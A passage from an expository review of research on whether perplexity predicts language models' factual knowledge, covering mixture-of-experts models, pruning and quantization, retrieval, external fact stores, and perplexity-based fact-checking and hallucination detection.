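Many of the 46 tasks don't test factual recall, so the 39% figure is weak evidence about TriviaQA in particular. Lourie and colleagues also show that a trend can be missing because the models compared are too similar. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one study with a narrow range of losses, but did in another with a wider range. For the same reason, perplexity ranked Huang and colleagues' 19 models well but was little help in distinguishing the six best.

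### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Jelassi and colleagues found an important exception to this pattern, in which mixture-of-experts models answered factual questions better than dense models with equal perplexity. Another of their experiments suggests a reason. They had models memorize artificial phone books and recorded the largest book from which each model could recall at least 90% of the numbers. This size depended on the model's total number of parameters, including those in experts that were idle for any given token. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 42 million parameters per token beat a dense model with ten times as many.

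Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage at equal loss. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, they varied sparsity, the share of experts that stay idle for each token. On questions about world knowledge, a model's error followed its training loss closely at every level of sparsity. But on reading comprehension, sparser models did worse at the same loss, perhaps because they perform less computation per token.

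In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with models that had 8 to 256 experts per layer and were trained on 125 billion tokens. TriviaQA errors fell steadily as training loss fell, and sparsity made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, adding experts beyond a certain point lowered training loss but made the answers worse.

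Two differences in method may explain the disagreement with Jelassi and colleagues. Nakamura and colleagues tested only models with mixture-of-experts layers, so they had no dense model for comparison. Jelassi and colleagues' training data included benchmark questions, which may have favored the models with more storage. Results from public models don't settle the matter, but they show no sign of a large effect. Mixtral-8x7B scored 2.3 points higher on TriviaQA than predicted by the line through Huang and colleagues' 19 models, and Jamba, which also uses experts, scored 1.1 points lower than predicted.

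Experiments with looped transformers, which save parameters by running the same layers several times, also suggest that recall follows perplexity more closely than reasoning does. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a 12-layer model that ran its layers twice scored 34.3 on mathematics problems, against 29.3 for an ordinary 24-layer model with better perplexity. On questions they had to answer from memory, the looped models fell behind by about as much as their perplexity would suggest. If this holds generally, factual recall is one of the abilities that perplexity predicts best.

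### Equal loss before further training

Two studies that people might cite against using perplexity as a proxy for factual accuracy are about a different use of models. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022), models with almost the same pre-training loss performed differently on later tasks. The researchers produced such models by training past the point where the loss stopped improving, by increasing the model's size and by changing the training algorithm. Longer training and larger size both improved performance on those tasks.

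Liu and colleagues mostly studied models that fill in a hidden word, trained on simplified artificial text. They could calculate the correct probability of every hidden word, and they trained the models until their predictions nearly matched it. Two models that give the same probabilities for every possible input must also give the same answers. Differences between the models appeared only when the researchers trained a classifier on the models' internal representations or trained the whole model further. The tasks involved categories such as the grammatical role of a symbol, and none tested factual recall.

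Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar effect in models much closer to those in use. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step. The researchers trained three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same data with different amounts of it, then trained each version further on reasoning tasks in mathematics, medicine and other subjects:

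| Weight decay | Loss before further training | Perplexity compared with the first row | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | – | Lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 1.2% higher | Noticeably better |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 10% higher | Noticeably better |

With a 10% difference in perplexity, the first version would probably score higher on a test of recall before further training, but Han and colleagues didn't run one. Their tasks also rewarded working through a problem in steps, so the improvement might have little to do with stored facts. Even in this study, models with lower loss tended to do better after further training. The result gives developers reason for caution when they choose a base model by its loss and then turn it into an assistant, but it doesn't contradict the correlations for base models.

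### What one average leaves out

TriviaQA accuracy is also an average, so a model can score well overall and still get almost everything wrong on some subjects. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalog, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software compared the title, authors, year and other details of each reference with real publications, and a language model judged whether the reference fitted the topic. Multiplying the two results gave a score from 0 to 1.

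For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the formula

$$\text{score}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic, a stand-in for how often the topic appeared in training data. Size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores across models and topics, and topic frequency explained another 18%. Putting the most and least common topics into the formula gives:

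| Dense model | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this formula, a model ten times larger would score as well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer publications. The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and averaged 0.85 across all topics. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, a rare topic. To score 0.90 on rural school dropout, a dense model would need about 33 trillion parameters according to the published coefficients, or about 50 trillion according to the researchers' estimate. Both figures are far above the model sizes used to fit the formula.

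Models' correct references show the same dependence on frequency. The median citation count of the works correctly referenced was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model's correct references were typically to less famous work.

Smith and colleagues didn't measure perplexity, but their results suggest it will be least informative about large models' knowledge of rare facts. Once a model knows most of the common facts, further growth mainly adds rare ones, and Lu and Zhang's experiments showed that those have little effect on average loss. Two large models could therefore have nearly the same perplexity on web pages and similar TriviaQA scores, yet differ considerably on obscure subjects. This might also help explain why perplexity did so poorly at ranking the largest of Huang and colleagues' models, although a simpler explanation is that those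 models had similar TriviaQA scores.

The formula covers only scholarly references in English, and the number of publications is an imperfect measure of what the models trained on. It also leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. Models with the same number of parameters but different training differed by up to 0.23 in their scores, which neither size nor topic frequency can explain. Measuring those models' loss on text about each topic would show whether perplexity explains the difference.

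## Does perplexity register a change in what a model knows?

Perplexity usually rises when a model loses knowledge and falls when it gains some, but the size of the change is a poor measure of how much knowledge was lost or gained. Perplexity changes clearly when a model is broadly damaged or learns many new facts that the test text uses. It barely changes when a model loses rare facts, when a right answer drops from first to third in the model's ranking, or when a model learns facts that the test text never mentions.

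The evidence comes from experiments that alter a single model, which are a cleaner test than comparisons between model families. Differences in size or training data could explain why GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B differed on FACTOR. A model and its altered copy share training and a tokenizer, so their perplexities are directly comparable. Researchers can also test the copy only on questions the original answered correctly, so that each wrong answer reflects something the model lost rather than something it never learned.

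### Removing or rounding a model's weights

Most of these experiments compress a model so that it takes less memory or computation to run. Pruning sets some of its weights, or parameters, to zero, and the share of zeros is the model's sparsity. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Two popular methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, use a sample of text to estimate which weights matter least. Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a few values so that it can be stored in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16.

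By 2023, developers of pruning methods were reporting that they could remove half of a model's weights with little effect on perplexity. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, tested such claims with LLM-KICK, a collection of harder tasks. They pruned Vicuna, a family of chatbots built on LLaMA, and saw no significant change in perplexity until they had removed 45 to 60% of the weights. But on trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, several pruning methods kept accuracy within 5% of the original's only up to 20 or 25% of weights removed, and losses were serious by 25 to 30%. Quantization did better overall, but even the mild 8-bit form reduced accuracy on these questions by 8 to 10%. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model picks an answer from a list, fell less steeply.

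In the same year, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, separated the recall of facts from the use of information in the prompt. They pruned four LLaMA and OPT models in steps and looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy on a task stayed within 5% of the originals'. The table combines these limits with the perplexity of two of the models:

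| Weights removed | LLaMA-13B perplexity | OPT-30B perplexity | Tasks that reach their limit here |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 10.9 | – |
| 30% | 6.8 | 11.0 | TriviaQA from memory |
| 40% | 7.1 | 11.1 | WebQuestions, another trivia set, from memory |
| 50% | 7.8 | 11.4 | TriviaQA with a supporting passage |
| 60% | 10.0 | 12.2 | Natural Questions with a supporting passage; learning a simple classification rule from examples |
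| 70% | 20.0 | 14.6 | Answering from a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training |

Recall failed first, when perplexity had risen by only 1 to 3%. At 60% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-13B had risen by half, yet on average the models could still use a passage in the prompt almost as well as before. So perplexity can also exaggerate how much pruning harms a model's ability to use supplied documents.

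However, a 3% rise in perplexity matters more than it seems to. For LLaMA-13B, it amounts to 0.03 nats per token, or about 0.01 bits per character if a token averages four characters. Among the 19 public models that Huang and colleagues compared, a gap of that size went with a difference of about two points on TriviaQA. For comparison, a 5% relative loss of accuracy is three points for a model that scores 60%. The early studies therefore showed, in part, that people were underestimating the importance of small changes in perplexity.

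### The order of damage and its size

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, by Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), is the most careful test of whether perplexity can rank quantization settings by how much accuracy they remove. They quantized activations, the values a model computes as it runs, to four or six bits, and tried several settings on each of four models. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings on the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

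They also conclude that perplexity understates the damage, because at the best settings it rose by 6 to 16% while accuracy on these questions fell by 10 to 23%. This comparison is weak evidence, since percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy are on different scales. With the best method for Qwen3-4B, for example, perplexity rose by 10% and TriviaQA accuracy fell by about six points. The line through Huang and colleagues' models, applied in the same rough way as before, predicts a fall of about seven points. For this mild kind of damage, a rise in perplexity seems to go with about the same loss of accuracy as an equal difference in perplexity between two models.

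That rule fails badly in two of their other results. When they replaced the real rounding errors in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same size, perplexity was the same but the model lost 3.1 times as much TriviaQA accuracy. In Qwen3-1.7B, two settings differed by only 0.05 nats, but the one with the worse perplexity lost 11 points more on TriviaQA, where the rule would predict about four.

The second case has a known mechanism. The worse setting rounded the activations directly, while the better one first applied a rotation, which spreads out extreme values. Without the rotation, a few large values determine how coarse the rounding is. Six-bit rounding has 31 positive levels, so if the largest value is 62, the levels are two apart and every value between -1 and 1 becomes zero. The rounding then erases many small signals instead of slightly distorting all of them.

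Severe quantization makes the size of the loss even harder to judge from perplexity. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested small models in the compressed formats that people download to run on their own computers. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, perplexity rose by similar amounts in two of the models, 44.7% and 47.6%, but the first lost 3.6% of its definitions and the second lost 43.6%.

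Most models with fewer than two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their definitions at this level, usually several times what they lost in the ability to use the words. The original Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. One compressed version output that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, but used it in every sentence it was asked to write, including one about taking a dirge through Europe. Knowing a word's meaning isn't quite the same as knowing a fact about the world, but the example shows how a model can still write fluently about something it no longer knows.

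### When the order is wrong too

The 33 correct pairs came from variations on one technique. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found in *Damage Predicts Recovery* that perplexity is less reliable for choosing between different techniques. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B in six ways for use in finance, measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text, and tested it on two groups of tasks. One group was classification, such as judging whether a sentence about a company is positive. The other was mostly numerical questions, many of which require calculations from a financial report.

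| Method | Type | Perplexity | Points lost on classification | Points lost on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant | 8-bit quantization | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 4-bit quantization | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 4-bit quantization | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rounding | 4-bit quantization | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT | Half the weights removed | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
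| Wanda | Half the weights removed | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

The six methods rank in the same order by perplexity as by classification performance. On numerical questions, GPTQ does not fit this pattern. It has better perplexity than AWQ but lost 3.8 points more, which is too large a difference to be chance with more than 5,000 questions. It also did slightly worse than simple rounding, although that 0.4-point gap could easily be chance.

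The choice of calibration text may be responsible. GPTQ adjusts the rounded weights to keep the model's internal calculations close to the original's on a sample of text. Here the sample came from Wikipedia, as did the text used to measure perplexity. AWQ also uses a sample, but only to choose how to scale the weights. GPTQ could have preserved the model's behavior on Wikipedia text especially well, at the expense of other abilities. Ye and colleagues suggest something similar but note that their comparison can't establish it. Anyone comparing compression methods by perplexity should at least measure it on text unlike the calibration sample.

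These results are weak evidence about stored facts, because most of the numerical questions include the report that contains the figures. Some of the loss also comes from models that never finish their answers. The most damaged pruned model reached the length limit on about 45% of the questions, compared with under 4% for the original. It was usually repeating itself or drifting off the subject when it did. The closest thing to a test of knowledge was a set of multiple-choice questions from a financial analysts' exam, on which GPTQ scored two points lower than AWQ.

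### Rare answers go first

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, examined which facts a model loses. They damaged eight assistant models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting whole layers, and the other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They tested every damaged model on 16 tasks and recorded how often it still correctly answered each item that the intact model had answered correctly.

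Facts with rare answers were lost first. For questions about capital cities, survival had a median correlation of 0.42 with how often the country and its capital appear together in a large public collection of training text. For science questions, the correlation between survival and the frequency of the answer was 0.38. In a control task, where the models looked up codes given in the prompt and had nothing to recall, the correlation was only 0.08. The pattern held for each of the seven kinds of damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's results agree with it, since a fact that none of their other three models knew was six to eight times as likely to disappear as one that all three knew.

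Another 2026 study, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached the opposite conclusion, that compression reduces accuracy more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Wang and Bagci attribute the disagreement to that study sorting questions by the popularity of the subject instead of the answer, and not limiting the comparison to facts the original model knew. In their own data, compressed models were more likely to retain a capital if it was well known, even among countries of similar prominence, but a country's prominence made no consistent difference once they held the frequency of its capital constant.

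Models first lose the facts that affect perplexity least, as in Lu and Zhang's experiments with 4-bit training. This explains much of the loss of knowledge that perplexity does not reflect.

Wang and Bagci then tested whether they could estimate a model's losses without using questions with known answers. They tried three signals: the rise in log-loss on a fixed text, the difference between the damaged and intact models' predictions on that text, and how often the damaged model broke a simple formatting rule. For each signal, they fitted a curve to seven models and used it to predict the eighth model's average loss across the 16 tasks. They scored the predictions by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming the average loss every time.

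| Signal | R-squared on the held-out model |
|---|---|
| Formatting failures | 0.38 |
| Difference from the intact model's predictions | −0.15 |
| Rise in log-loss | −0.88 |

The rise in log-loss predicted the drop in task performance much less accurately than assuming the average drop did. This was a demanding test because a given rise had to mean the same drop in every model and for every kind of damage. A rule such as "a 10% rise in perplexity is acceptable" therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another, but perplexity could still rank several compressed copies of one model correctly. Most of the 16 tasks also tested abilities other than factual recall.

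### Recognizing an answer and producing it

Whether a compressed model still has a fact can depend on how someone asks for it. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then put the same questions to the model in two ways. In one, the model wrote the answer, and in the other, its choice was whichever of four possible answers it gave the highest probability. The questions were in several languages because pruning harmed some languages much more than others. Accuracy in writing answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

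They then looked only at questions that the original model had got right both by choosing from a list and by writing the answer. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model chose the correct answer from the list but wrote "the 15th century", which they marked as wrong, though it is vague rather than false.

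In such cases the right answer's first token usually still ranked high among the model's predictions. Its median rank was 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the original model had already failed to answer. Random sampling can produce an answer whose first token ranks third, whereas always choosing the most likely token cannot. With ten sampled answers per question, at least one was right for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. Accuracy on the single most likely answer fell much further, from 46.9% to 37.8%.

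Sampling ten answers can show what a model has retained, but it wouldn't help a user who doesn't know which of the ten is right. Adding one worked example to the prompt is more practical. In Swahili, it reduced the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5. The example may have helped partly by showing the expected style of answer, in which case some of the apparent loss came from a strict scoring rule.

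Wang and Bagci found the same difference across seven kinds of damage, though a smaller one. In their model of the results, if compression leaves 80% of a language model's above-chance accuracy at choosing answers, it leaves about 73% of its accuracy at writing them. If the language model has to write each answer twice, separated by a comma, only 23% remains. Most of that further loss comes from formatting errors, because most of the badly formatted replies still contained the right answer.

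Perplexity barely rises when the right token becomes less probable, and it doesn't show whether a wrong token has become the most probable one. FACTOR has a different weakness here, because it tests only whether a model can recognize the true completion among those supplied. Wen and colleagues' multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%, and FACTOR accuracy might also hold up well in a pruned model that had become much worse at writing true statements. Someone could test this by scoring a pruned model on FACTOR and then having it complete the same sentences itself.

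### Looking facts up

Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, by giving a model access to more facts. Muhlgay and colleagues did this with FACTOR, using a retrieval method from *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. A search program takes the last 32 tokens of the text, finds a Wikipedia passage that shares many words with them, and places it at the start of the model's input. The researchers removed the test articles from the search collection so the model couldn't copy the true completion from its source.

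The relative gains in FACTOR accuracy were smaller than the perplexity reductions in the earlier work. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that retrieval lowered GPT-2 models' perplexity as much as making them two to three times larger would. In *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025), retrieval cut OPT-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 12.7 to 10.83, or 15%. Retrieved text also lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 20.0 to 16.56, but text generated by a language model raised it to 24.91, so the improvement depended on what the added text contained and not just on how much there was.

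The OPT models' own scores are a better basis for judging retrieval's effect than a comparison of percentages. Across these models, FACTOR accuracy rises by about four points for every 10% cut in perplexity, so a 15% cut should raise it by about six points. If retrieval raised accuracy by much less than that on the same articles, its effect on perplexity would have come largely from something other than facts.

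Shared wording is a likely reason that retrieved passages lower perplexity. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) studied RETRO, a type of model designed to use retrieved passages. Its perplexity was 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with passages chosen for similar meaning, and 8.95 with passages chosen for overlapping words. A passage that repeats the names and phrases of the text makes the next words easier to predict, whether or not it contains the fact in question. The paper doesn't test factual accuracy, so it can't rule out that the passages with more overlapping words also supplied more facts.

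### Moving facts out of the model

*Co-LMLM* goes further by training a model to look up facts instead of memorizing them. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used other models to mark facts, such as dates and birthplaces, in a collection of text. They stored about 240 million facts from Wikipedia in an external database. The model is not trained to predict the marked words, but it learns to produce a special token just before them. That token triggers a search that uses the model's internal state as the query. The software inserts the fact it finds into the text, and the model continues writing from there.

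They compared these models with ordinary ones of the same size and trained on the same Wikipedia text. Perplexity is for articles from Simple English Wikipedia, and FActScore is for short biographies that the models wrote:

| Model | Perplexity | FActScore | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 135 million parameters | 14.4 | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Co-LMLM, 135 million | 11.8 | 35.0% | 28.4% |
| Ordinary, 360 million | 14.0 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
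| Co-LMLM, 360 million | 10.5 | 34.2% | 31.4% |

The fact store cut perplexity by 18% in the smaller model and 25% in the larger one, and more than tripled FActScore in both. This is good evidence that perplexity falls when a model gains access to much more knowledge, because FActScore doesn't use the models' probabilities.

The effect is so visible here because looking facts up improves predictions of common and rare facts alike, whereas pruning at first removes mainly the rare ones. The smaller model's log-loss fell by 0.2 nats per token. If one token in ten belongs to a fact, and all of the improvement falls on those tokens, their loss fell by an average of 2 nats each, which makes the right token about seven times as probable.

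The table also shows that perplexity fell by another 11% from the smaller Co-LMLM to the larger one, while FActScore stayed about the same. Both models use the same store, and the larger one presumably predicts ordinary words better. Someone who saw only the perplexities might expect the larger model's biographies to be more accurate.

Feldman and colleagues also prevented the models from using the database. TriviaQA accuracy dropped to 4.7% for the smaller model and 6.0% for the larger, slightly below the ordinary models, which confirms that most of the knowledge was in the database. Yet their FActScores, 18.0% and 18.7%, remained well above those of the ordinary models. Since they were no better at answering questions from memory, they may have scored higher by writing about different things or making safer claims.

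The perplexity gain also depends on whether the test text uses the facts in the store. Simple English Wikipedia was a favorable test text because the full Wikipedia contains most of the same information. Adding facts from general web pages expanded the store to 2.2 billion entries. This made perplexity slightly worse on the Simple English articles but substantially better on held-out web pages.

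## Is a passage with lower perplexity more likely to be true?

A passage with lower perplexity is somewhat more likely to be true, but the difference is usually too small to rely on. Using one model's scores to decide which of several passages to believe works fairly well when the passages are nearly identical, as in a FACTOR item. When they differ in wording, length or subject, those differences often change the score more than an error does.

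### Pairs and thresholds

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, list the perplexities of some short claims under GPT-2 Small. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" has a perplexity of 97. Changing "prevents" to "helps" makes it false and raises the perplexity to 201. A true sentence about Beyoncé's fame has a perplexity of only 23. Suppose an error in that sentence also doubled its perplexity:

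| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beyoncé, true | 23 |
| Beyoncé, false (invented figure) | 48 |
| Hand-washing, true | 97 |
| Hand-washing, false | 201 |

In both pairs, the true sentence has lower perplexity than its false version. But no single perplexity threshold separates the true sentences from the false ones, because the false sentence about Beyoncé has half the perplexity of the true one about hand-washing. Length also affects perplexity, because the opening words are hard to predict and make up a larger share of a short text.

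A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the log-loss of true sentences has a standard deviation of *s*, and an error adds *d* on average, with a standard deviation of *e*. If everything is normally distributed, the chance that the false sentence has the higher perplexity is

$$P_{\text{same sentence}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{e}\right),\qquad P_{\text{unrelated sentences}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2s^2+e^2}}\right)$$

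If *d* and *e* are 0.1 nats and *s* is 0.5, the false version of a sentence has higher perplexity than the true version 84% of the time. When a true sentence and a false one are unrelated, the false one has higher perplexity only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers call this second probability, for a randomly chosen true text and a randomly chosen false one, the AUC.

### Early fact-checkers

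Using perplexity to check facts drew attention during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, trained GPT-2 Small further on sentences from scientific papers, then labeled a claim false if its perplexity was above a threshold. The threshold was between 15 and 24, depending on which claims they used to set it. "COVID-19 spreads from person to person" scored 3.4, while a false claim about vitamin C scored 42. But true advice to avoid touching the eyes, nose and mouth scored 26.5, above every threshold they used.

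The method labeled 75.4% of 142 scientific claims correctly. Because 101 of those claims were false, this is only four points better than calling every claim false. On 340 political claims, its accuracy was 74.4%, three points worse than calling them all false, although it did recognize some true claims. Lee and colleagues found that true claims with unusual sentence structure could have extremely high perplexity.

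In 2021 Lee and colleagues placed evidence directly before each claim and calculated the claim's perplexity given that evidence. They used 6,666 claims that other researchers had written by altering Wikipedia sentences, half of them supported by the evidence. With 50 labeled examples to set the perplexity threshold, GPT-2 XL reached 73.7% accuracy with the evidence and 56.7% without it, so most of the gain over guessing came from the evidence. However, GPT-2's training data excluded Wikipedia, and a model with more relevant knowledge might have done better without the evidence.

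Even when a model is given evidence, a claim's perplexity may depend more on the words it shares with the evidence than on whether the evidence supports it. The researchers added a negated copy of each scientific COVID-19 claim, so that exactly half of the enlarged set was true. With two labeled examples, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, close to guessing. In an example from the 2020 study, the evidence against a claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 was a statement that no current evidence indicated such an effect. That statement repeats most of the claim, which makes the claim easier to predict.

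### True and false sentences with matched perplexity

A model might still hold information about errors that perplexity misses. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, using true and false sentences of similar perplexity. They started from a dataset by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had filled in templates to make sentences such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" and made false versions by inserting random values. Many of the false sentences were absurd, including one about zebras that fly.

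Servedio and colleagues filled each template with every possible value and used the model under test to calculate the perplexity of each resulting sentence. They kept a true sentence only if its perplexity was in the lowest tenth, which they took as a sign that the model had learned the fact. They then chose a false version from those with a perplexity less than 10% above the true sentence's, favoring the lowest. For tantalum, whose chemical symbol is Ta, this replaced the random error "Cs" with the more plausible "Tm".

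The true and false sentences in the new dataset had similar average perplexities, and the false sentences often had the lower average. This resulted from the selection rule, which set no lower limit on perplexity, so it doesn't show how often falsehoods have low perplexity in ordinary text. But for many facts a model has probably learned, it is easy to find a false sentence with similar or lower perplexity. Servedio and colleagues also noticed that some endings had low perplexity whatever the subject of the sentence, presumably because those words are common.

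They then trained small classifiers on the values inside the model after it had read each sentence. To check that a classifier hadn't merely learned about one subject, they tested it on a topic absent from its training. These are the accuracies for the best layer of each model, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Test sentences | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, with random errors | 83% | 72% |
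| New dataset, with matched perplexity | 74% | 65% |
| The models' own answers to trivia questions | 59% | 58% |

The first two rows are averages over the same five topics, with classifiers trained on the original dataset. Classifiers trained on the new dataset gave similar results, 77% and 64%. The models' internal values therefore contained information about truth that was missing from the sentence's perplexity.

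The last row is closer to practical use, and the results are much worse. The researchers had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time. Llama-2-7B, for instance, sometimes wrote that Guinevere was married to Arthur and sometimes that she was married to Lancelot. Classifiers trained on such answers did only slightly better than guessing. The test was deliberately difficult, since the model was inconsistent on every question, but these are also the questions where a user would most want a warning.

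### Changing the wording but not the facts

Perplexity can also rise when a sentence stays just as true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors or stray punctuation to true and false statements, or rearranged them into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*. All three changes raised average perplexity, and it rose further as they added more typing errors or punctuation marks.

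The training data of the OLMo models is public, so the researchers could check directly what perplexity was measuring. Across different versions of one dataset, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with a measure of how often the statements' six-token sequences appeared in the training data. Perplexity was lower for familiar phrasing, and a popular myth can be as familiar as a well-known fact.

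The altered wording also made it harder for other methods to tell true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues tested ten models with two kinds of classifier trained on the models' internal values, and asked the models directly whether each statement was correct. On the original dataset by Azaria and Mitchell, all three methods had an AUC of at least 96% with Llama 3.1 8B. For most models the AUC fell as perplexity rose, even though they retrained the classifiers on the altered sentences. Among the models they compared, the decline was steepest for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, and very slight for Gemma-3 4B.

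High perplexity may therefore be a useful warning that a truth detector is reading unfamiliar text, even when it is a poor guide to whether the text is true. But the warning would miss some cases, since translating the statements into French and Spanish made the classifiers less accurate without measurably raising perplexity.

Negating the statements reversed the truth of every one but left average perplexity unchanged. This is weaker evidence against perplexity than it seems. The dataset mixed true and false statements, so the average could have stayed the same even if each false statement had a higher perplexity than its true counterpart.

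### Articles by privately trained models

The experiments so far used sentences written or altered by researchers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* instead tested articles written by models. Some of these models were trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model can learn from any one record. Adding or removing a record may multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small permitted chance of failure, so a smaller ε means stricter privacy. To meet the limit, the training software caps each record's influence and adds random noise to every update.

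The researchers trained GPT-J-6B further on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, treating each sequence of 512 tokens as one record. The collection included 231 science articles and 124 articles related to AI, all chosen to be absent from the model's original training data. They then gave each model the titles and had it write the articles. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, split the results into separate claims and checked them against the real articles. The average FActScores were:

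| Further training | Science articles | AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 32.9% |
| Without privacy | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| With privacy, ε = 16 | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| With stricter privacy, ε = 8 | 53.5% | 31.6% |

On science, training with privacy lowered the model's score by about 2.5 points, more than half of what it had gained from the new articles. Yet for many science topics, the private model with ε = 16 wrote articles with lower average perplexity than the model trained without privacy did. When the researchers plotted perplexity against FActScore for all the generated science articles, lower perplexity did not predict a higher score.

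What the perplexities of these generated articles mean depends on which model calculated them, and the paper's discussion of the result doesn't name it. If each model scored its own articles, low perplexity means that the model wrote tokens to which it gave high probability. If a single model scored them all, low perplexity means that the writing was conventional by that model's standard. In either case, an article full of errors could have low perplexity.

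One topic was AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google. Both private models wrote about it as a video game. The ε = 16 model repeatedly described two types of enemies, and the ε = 8 model repeatedly named an invented development company. Descriptions of video games follow a familiar pattern, so such an article could easily have low perplexity. The model trained without privacy also made false claims about AlphaEvolve, but identified it as an AI model.

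Private models also repeated their errors more often. The researchers grouped similar false claims from the science articles and found that 28.5% of the groups from the model with the strictest privacy appeared in more than one article on the same topic, compared with 23.2% for the model without privacy. Some of the errors were therefore consistent results of training rather than occasional slips.

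Two features of the study could hide a weak relationship between perplexity and accuracy. The plot combines articles on many subjects, some easier to write about than others. Comparing several articles by one model on the same topic would remove that difference. The automatic fact-checking was also noisy, and on a sample of AI articles its agreement with human annotators was between 0.23 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study is good evidence that perplexity can't replace fact-checking of such articles, but it doesn't establish that perplexity is unrelated to accuracy.

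### Perplexity as a hallucination detector

Researchers who build hallucination detectors still use perplexity as a low-compute baseline, usually by having a model score its own answer. *CHORD* (2026) warns that perplexity is sensitive to surface form, answer length and tokenization, so the paper normalizes for length and computes perplexity with the model and tokenizer that produced the answer.

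For short answers, perplexity predicts accuracy better than guessing, but not well. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, tested Llama-2-7B's answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Perplexity had an AUC of 61.7%, where 50% is chance. A score based on one extreme token instead of the average had an AUC of 57.6%. Checking whether several sampled answers agreed reached 76.9%, and a classifier trained on the model's internal values reached 83.9%.

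*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared an answer's log-loss with semantic entropy, a popular method based on repeated sampling. The software groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. If nine of ten answers give 1985 as the year and one gives 1987, the entropy is 0.33 nats. If they split four, three and three among different years, it is 1.09, which suggests that the model is unsure. Two phrasings of the same answer count as one. For Llama 3.2 3B, the results were:

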